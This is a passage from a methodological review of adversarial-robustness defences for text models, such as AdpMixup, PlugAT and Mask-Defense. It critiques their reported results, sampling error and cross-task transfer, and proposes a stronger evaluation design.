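| SST-2 | 872 | 45.5 / 62.9 / 67.3 | 4.5 | 40.2 / 58.7 / 60.2 | 1.5 |
| IMDB | 2,500 | 52.8 / 71.7 / 82.2 | 10.5 | 52.1 / 61.6 / 75.8 | 14.2 |

AdpMixup led on every dataset. With the six attacks counted separately, it beat joint training in all 30 comparisons on RoBERTa and in 26 of 30 on BERT. The direction of the result is consistent, at least on these fixed adversarial sets.

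The size of the lead is much less consistent. IMDB accounts for more than half of BERT's total lead, and without it the average lead falls from 5.3 points to 3.1. The largest lead, 27.7 points, comes from BERT on IMDB under TextFooler. Joint training scored 55.5% there, barely above the 52.0% with no defence, so a poor baseline run may explain much of that lead.

Some individual results are also much lower than the averages. BERT with AdpMixup averages 66.4% against word attacks, but scores 38.5% on SST-2 under BAE and 43.5% on RTE under PSO, both below the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

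On adversarial MRPC text, a model that ignores its input does about as well as AdpMixup. Three RoBERTa models, each trained only on adversarial text from a different attack, all scored 68.4% on clean MRPC, 70.0% on its DeepWordBug set and 72.6% on its TextBugger set. Separately trained models are unlikely to match this exactly unless they all give every sentence pair the same answer. These models scored 68.6%, 65.8% and 63.2% on the TextFooler, BAE and PSO sets, where AdpMixup scored 68.6%, 65.1% and 62.9%. AdpMixup does far better on clean text, scoring about 90%, but its adversarial scores on MRPC are weak evidence of robustness.

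### Sampling error within and between tasks

A test set is a sample, so its accuracy $p$ has a margin of error that depends on the number of examples, $n$. The usual 95% margin is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 70% accuracy, the margin of error is 5.4 points on RTE, which has 277 examples, 4.4 on MRPC, 3.0 on SST-2, 1.8 on IMDB and 1.2 on QNLI. A four-point lead is therefore convincing on QNLI but could be due to chance on RTE.

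The adversarial sets may be smaller than the clean ones. Under PSO, nine of the ten RTE scores for undefended RoBERTa and its whole-model baselines match a whole number of correct answers out of 135, such as 51/135 (37.8%) and 95/135 (70.4%). If the set has 135 examples, the margin of error would be 7.7 points. The SST-2 set under BAE seems to have 58 sentences, so AdpMixup's 11.6-point lead there amounts to about seven sentences.

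More test sentences would not reduce the uncertainty about new tasks, which depends on how much the lead varies from one task to another. If the five datasets were a random sample of tasks, with leads $L_i$ of standard deviation $s$, the 95% interval for the average lead over all such tasks would be

$$\bar{L} \pm 2.78\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{5}}$$

The multiplier is 2.78 instead of 1.96 because five values give only a rough estimate of $s$. For RoBERTa, $s$ is 3.3 points and the interval is 5.8 ± 4.0. For BERT, $s$ is 5.3 points and the interval is 5.3 ± 6.6, which includes zero. The range for a single new task is wider, at 5.8 ± 9.9 points for RoBERTa. These ranges are probably too narrow for tagging or question answering because the five datasets are so alike.

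### Unseen attacks, one task at a time

Averaged over datasets, AdpMixup gave some protection against attacks it had not trained on, but it sometimes did harm on individual datasets. Nguyen and Le trained adapters on each of the four word-based attacks and tested them on the two character-based attacks, which gives 80 comparisons across both models and all five datasets. In 13 of them, AdpMixup scored lower than the same model with no defence.

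The largest drop was on QNLI, where BERT scored 62.0% on the TextBugger set with no defence and 44.5% with AdpMixup adapters trained on BAE examples. With adapters trained on PWWS examples, it scored 86.3% on the same set. Whether the method protects against a new attack thus depends on the combination of task, training attack and test attack, and an average over any one of them can hide a failure.

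### Other kinds of task and other models

Cohen and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks, including 77-way classification, relations between words, and question answering. They also report consistent gains on test data from a different domain, including Arabic sarcasm detection and sentence pairs from other genres. They did not test against an actual attack, so these results support a claim about generalisation better than one about robustness.

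The method also changed with the task, from embedding perturbations for classification to GPT-5.2 rewrites for generated answers. The results therefore support a family of related methods, but they don't show that one method works on every task.

The evidence that AdpMixup works across models comes only from BERT-base and RoBERTa-large. Nguyen and Le leave GPT-style models and text generation to future work. Adapter width also differed between the two models, so a test on a third model would be more informative if it used one of the same widths.

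### Moving PlugAT's module between SST-2 and IMDB

Zheng and colleagues directly tested whether PlugAT's module transfers between tasks. They trained it on SST-2 and attached it to a BERT classifier for IMDB, then did the reverse. Under the TextFooler attack, the transferred module gave 34.0% accuracy on IMDB, compared with 22.5% for FreeLB and 20.0% for PGD. On SST-2, it gave 10.3%, compared with 4.5% for FreeLB and 5.4% for PGD.

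This comparison favours PlugAT because its module sat on a classifier fine-tuned on the target dataset, while the baselines had trained only on the source. Ordinary BERT scores 2.0% under attack on IMDB after training on SST-2, but 12.2% after training on IMDB. The module plays no part in that 10.2-point difference, which is almost as large as PlugAT's 11.5-point lead over FreeLB. Compared with the undefended classifier with the same clean training data, PlugAT gained 21.8 points on IMDB, FreeLB 20.5 and PGD 18.0.

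A fairer reference is the target's own classifier, first without a defence and then with a module trained on the target. If $A_0$ is accuracy under attack with no defence, $A_s$ with the module from the source and $A_t$ with a module from the target, the share of the protection that transfers is

$$R = \frac{A_s - A_0}{A_t - A_0}$$

| Target | No defence (%) | Transferred module (%) | Module trained on target (%) | PGD trained on target (%) | Share transferred |
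|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 12.2 | 34.0 | 36.1 | 34.5 | 91% |
| SST-2 | 4.9 | 10.3 | 20.8 | 16.5 | 34% |

On IMDB, the transferred module did about as well as adversarially training the whole network on IMDB. On SST-2, it provided only a third of the protection of a module trained there, and less than any of the full-model defences. The 95% ranges for the two shares, given the number of texts tested, are roughly 74% to 108% on IMDB and 19% to 49% on SST-2. The difference between the two directions of transfer is therefore probably real, although these ranges leave out variation between training runs.

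The transferred modules reduced clean accuracy from 94.2% to 93.8% on IMDB and from 92.5% to 91.4% on SST-2. Zheng and colleagues write that, on all three of their measures, the transferred module still outperforms BERT trained on each dataset. It does outperform BERT trained on the source dataset, but BERT trained on the target dataset has higher clean accuracy than the transferred module.

They suggest that the module transfers because the datasets are similar, or because adversarial training produces similar examples on both. They don't explain why transfer is so much better in one direction. The datasets differ in length and style but have the same labels and subject, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether a module would transfer from film reviews to tasks such as classifying news topics or answering questions.

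The transfer experiment from SST-2 to IMDB, like PlugAT's main experiment, lacks a control module trained on clean text. If a module trained on clean SST-2 text also raised accuracy on IMDB under attack, adversarial training would explain only part of the gain.

### Does training protect only the task it covers?

McDermott, Yang and Mao (2023), in *Robustifying Language Models with Test-Time Adaptation*, state that training-based defences can make a model robust only on the task it was trained on. They cite an earlier paper for this claim and do not test the claim themselves.

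PlugAT found that some protection transferred in both directions between SST-2 and IMDB. This contradicts the statement only if the two datasets count as different tasks, rather than as one task, film-review sentiment. A weaker version of the statement fits the evidence better. Protection can transfer between closely related datasets, but the amount is hard to predict, and nobody has shown that an adversarially trained text adapter protects a model on a very different task.

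McDermott and colleagues offer an alternative, Mask-Defense, that needs no training for each task and does not query the classifier it protects. It hides each word of an incoming text in turn and uses an ordinary BERT model to predict the hidden word. It then takes the words that are hardest for BERT to predict and replaces up to three of them with likely words of similar meaning.

Mask-Defense used the same two settings, the number of replacements and the required similarity, for news topics and Yelp reviews. It restored the correct label for 79.0% of the news items and 75.6% of the reviews that TextFooler had successfully attacked. It also kept the correct label on at least 98% of the clean texts that the classifier had got right. The similar results on the two tasks are encouraging, and they are more convincing because the settings stayed the same.

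But the attacks targeted the classifier without Mask-Defense in front of it. The news items that Mask-Defense repaired had an average loss of 1.28 before the repair, compared with 2.24 for those it failed to repair, so the method works best on texts that barely fooled the classifier. Like AdpMixup, it may fail against an attacker who keeps substituting words after the label flips. Mask-Defense is still a useful control for a transferred adapter, provided the attack targets the complete system in both cases.

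### A model for transfer tests

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, from February 2026, has the best design for testing whether a defence holds up in different settings. It covers three kinds of model that score texts. A retriever finds passages relevant to a query, a reranker sorts those passages more carefully, and a reward model rates a chatbot's answers. Attacks that edit a text are judged similarly on all three. They succeed if they make an irrelevant passage rank first or a rejected answer outscore the preferred one.

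The study tests every combination of five training methods and four or five attacks on each kind of model, and reports the ones where a method fails. The next table shows some of the results for training at medium strength. For HotFlip, which uses gradients to choose replacement tokens, the table gives the average number of edits needed, counting failed attacks as 512. Sentence injection inserts an unrelated sentence and succeeds if the text's score rises.

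| Training | Reranker, HotFlip edits | Reranker, injection success (%) | Reward model, HotFlip edits | Reward model, injection success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 61.8 | 21.1 | 93.8 | 2.33 |
| HotFlip | 178 | 21.8 | 258 | 2.04 |
| PGD on word vectors | 76.2 | 20.1 | 123 | 1.99 |
| Injection | 52.4 | 0.20 | 142 | 0.03 |
| Combined | 151 | 0.32 | 272 | 0.03 |

Training on injected sentences almost eliminated successful injections in both the reward model and the reranker. It also made the reward model harder to attack with HotFlip, but it made the reranker slightly easier to attack that way. Someone who tested only reward models would have concluded that training on injected sentences also protects against HotFlip.

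Combined training used simple character and word edits, HotFlip, PGD and injection. None of the training methods used replacements predicted by a masked language model, so an attack that uses them tests protection against an unseen method. Combined training raised the average number of edits this attack needed from 33.9 to 44.0 for the retriever, from 87.6 to 116 for the reranker, and from 48.6 to 83.1 for the reward model. The attack still succeeded more than 92% of the time on all three, so success rates alone would mostly have missed this improvement.

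Three other features are worth copying. The study trains at several strengths and tests whether robustness rises with strength, which is more convincing than a result at one well-chosen setting. It corrects its significance tests for the number of comparisons, which matters because it tests 70 correlations. Its attacks also run for up to 512 steps, with 256 candidates at each step. Repeating one test with fewer steps and candidates made the defence look much better than it was.

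The text-scoring study trains a separate model for each role, so it tests whether a training recipe works when repeated for each role and against unseen attacks, but not whether robustness transfers between tasks. The retriever is based on BERT, the reranker on Qwen3 and the reward model on Llama 3.2, so when a defence works for one role and not another, the cause could be the task or the underlying model. Model size may also matter, though larger models are not always more robust. Among three existing reward models from one family, the 3-billion-parameter version was generally more robust than either the 1-billion or the 8-billion one.

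### A stronger test

A test of all four claims should begin with one frozen model that can handle every task. A text-generating model is a better choice than BERT, which cannot write summaries. Such a model can also classify text by writing out the class labels as words, so it needs no new final layer for each task.

The tasks should fall into two groups. Researchers would use the development tasks to choose every setting, then run the held-out tasks once. One possible selection is:

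| Group | Task | Dataset | What the attack may change | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Sentiment, two labels | SST-2 | Any word, if the sentiment stays the same | Accuracy |
| Development | Sentence pairs, two labels | QNLI | Either text, if the label stays the same | Accuracy |
| Held out | Many-way classification | Banking77 | Any word that does not change the request | Accuracy |
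| Held out | Tagging names in text | CoNLL-2003 | Words outside the names | F1 score |
| Held out | Question answering | SQuAD | The passage, except the answer | F1 score |
| Held out | Summarisation | CNN/DailyMail | The article, if the facts stay the same | Overlap with the reference |

Tagging and question answering need special rules because an edit can change the correct answer in one place. For example, replacing "Paris" with "capital" turns a name into an ordinary noun, so the original tag would be wrong. Summaries have no label to flip, so researchers need to decide in advance how far the score must fall for an attack to count as successful.

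Cohen and colleagues found that a single perturbation size may not suit every task, but researchers can use the same rule to choose the size for each one. For example, they might try five sizes on validation data and keep the largest that lowers the score on clean text by less than one point. They should write down the rule, the module's size, the attacks and the standard for success before they see any held-out results. If they have to change the method for summaries, they should also report the original failure.

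A full test covers every combination of source and target task, which is 36 combinations for six tasks. Six of these use the same task as source and target, and they test whether the method works when retrained on each task. The other 30 test whether a module trained on one task protects a different one. Each target also needs comparison scores from the undefended model, a module trained on each source without adversarial training, and a model that always gives the same answer. With five seeds, this takes 30 adversarial training runs and 180 attack runs for each kind of attack, so most of the effort goes into testing.

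Gains on different tasks need a common scale, because a point of accuracy is not equivalent to a point of F1. One solution is to divide each gain by the number of points the undefended model lost under attack. On SST-2, TextFooler lowered BERT from 92.5% to 4.9%, a loss of 87.6 points. PlugAT recovered 15.9 of those points, or 18%, and on IMDB it recovered 29%. The transferred modules recovered 6% on SST-2 and 27% on IMDB. The original scores should stay in the table, because this ratio becomes unstable when an attack lowers the score only slightly.

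Alongside the average, a results table should include the lowest score, the smallest gain and the number of cells where the defence did harm. The average measures how useful a method is over many tasks, but an operator with one task needs to know how badly the method can fail. The lowest of 30 noisy results will look worse than it really is, so researchers should test that cell again on new examples.

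**Use paired intervals.** Two defences tested on the same inputs often succeed and fail on the same ones, so only the inputs where they disagree help to decide which is better. If $b$ inputs survive only with defence A and $c$ survive only with defence B, the difference and its margin are

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{(b+c) - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose that, under attack, 30 of RTE's 277 examples are classified correctly only with AdpMixup and 18 only with joint training. AdpMixup then leads by 12/277, or 4.3 points, the same as its average lead on BERT. Because both defences are tested on the same examples, the 95% margin of error is 4.9 points, compared with about 8.3 for separate samples, but the interval still includes zero. If the defences disagreed on 20% of inputs, a margin of three points would require about 850 examples.

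These intervals account for variation from the choice of test inputs but not from the random seed, so the calculation should also resample whole training runs. With 30 transfer cells, one or two would probably look significant by chance at the usual 5% level, so a correction such as the one used in the text-scoring study is necessary.

Claims that the method also works against unseen attacks and on other models are best tested separately, because changing the task, attack and model all at once would make any failure hard to explain. To test unseen attacks, researchers could train on word substitutions and test on misspellings, paraphrases and inserted sentences, with separate results for every task. To test other models, they could repeat the diagonal of the table on a second model family and on two sizes within one family.

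The pattern in the table matters more than its average. High values only on the diagonal would mean that the training method works but each module is specific to its task. High values between sentiment datasets and low ones elsewhere would suggest that modules transfer between related tasks. If one module protected all five other tasks and the same module trained without adversarial examples did not, that would be good evidence that adversarial training can teach an adapter something general about altered text.
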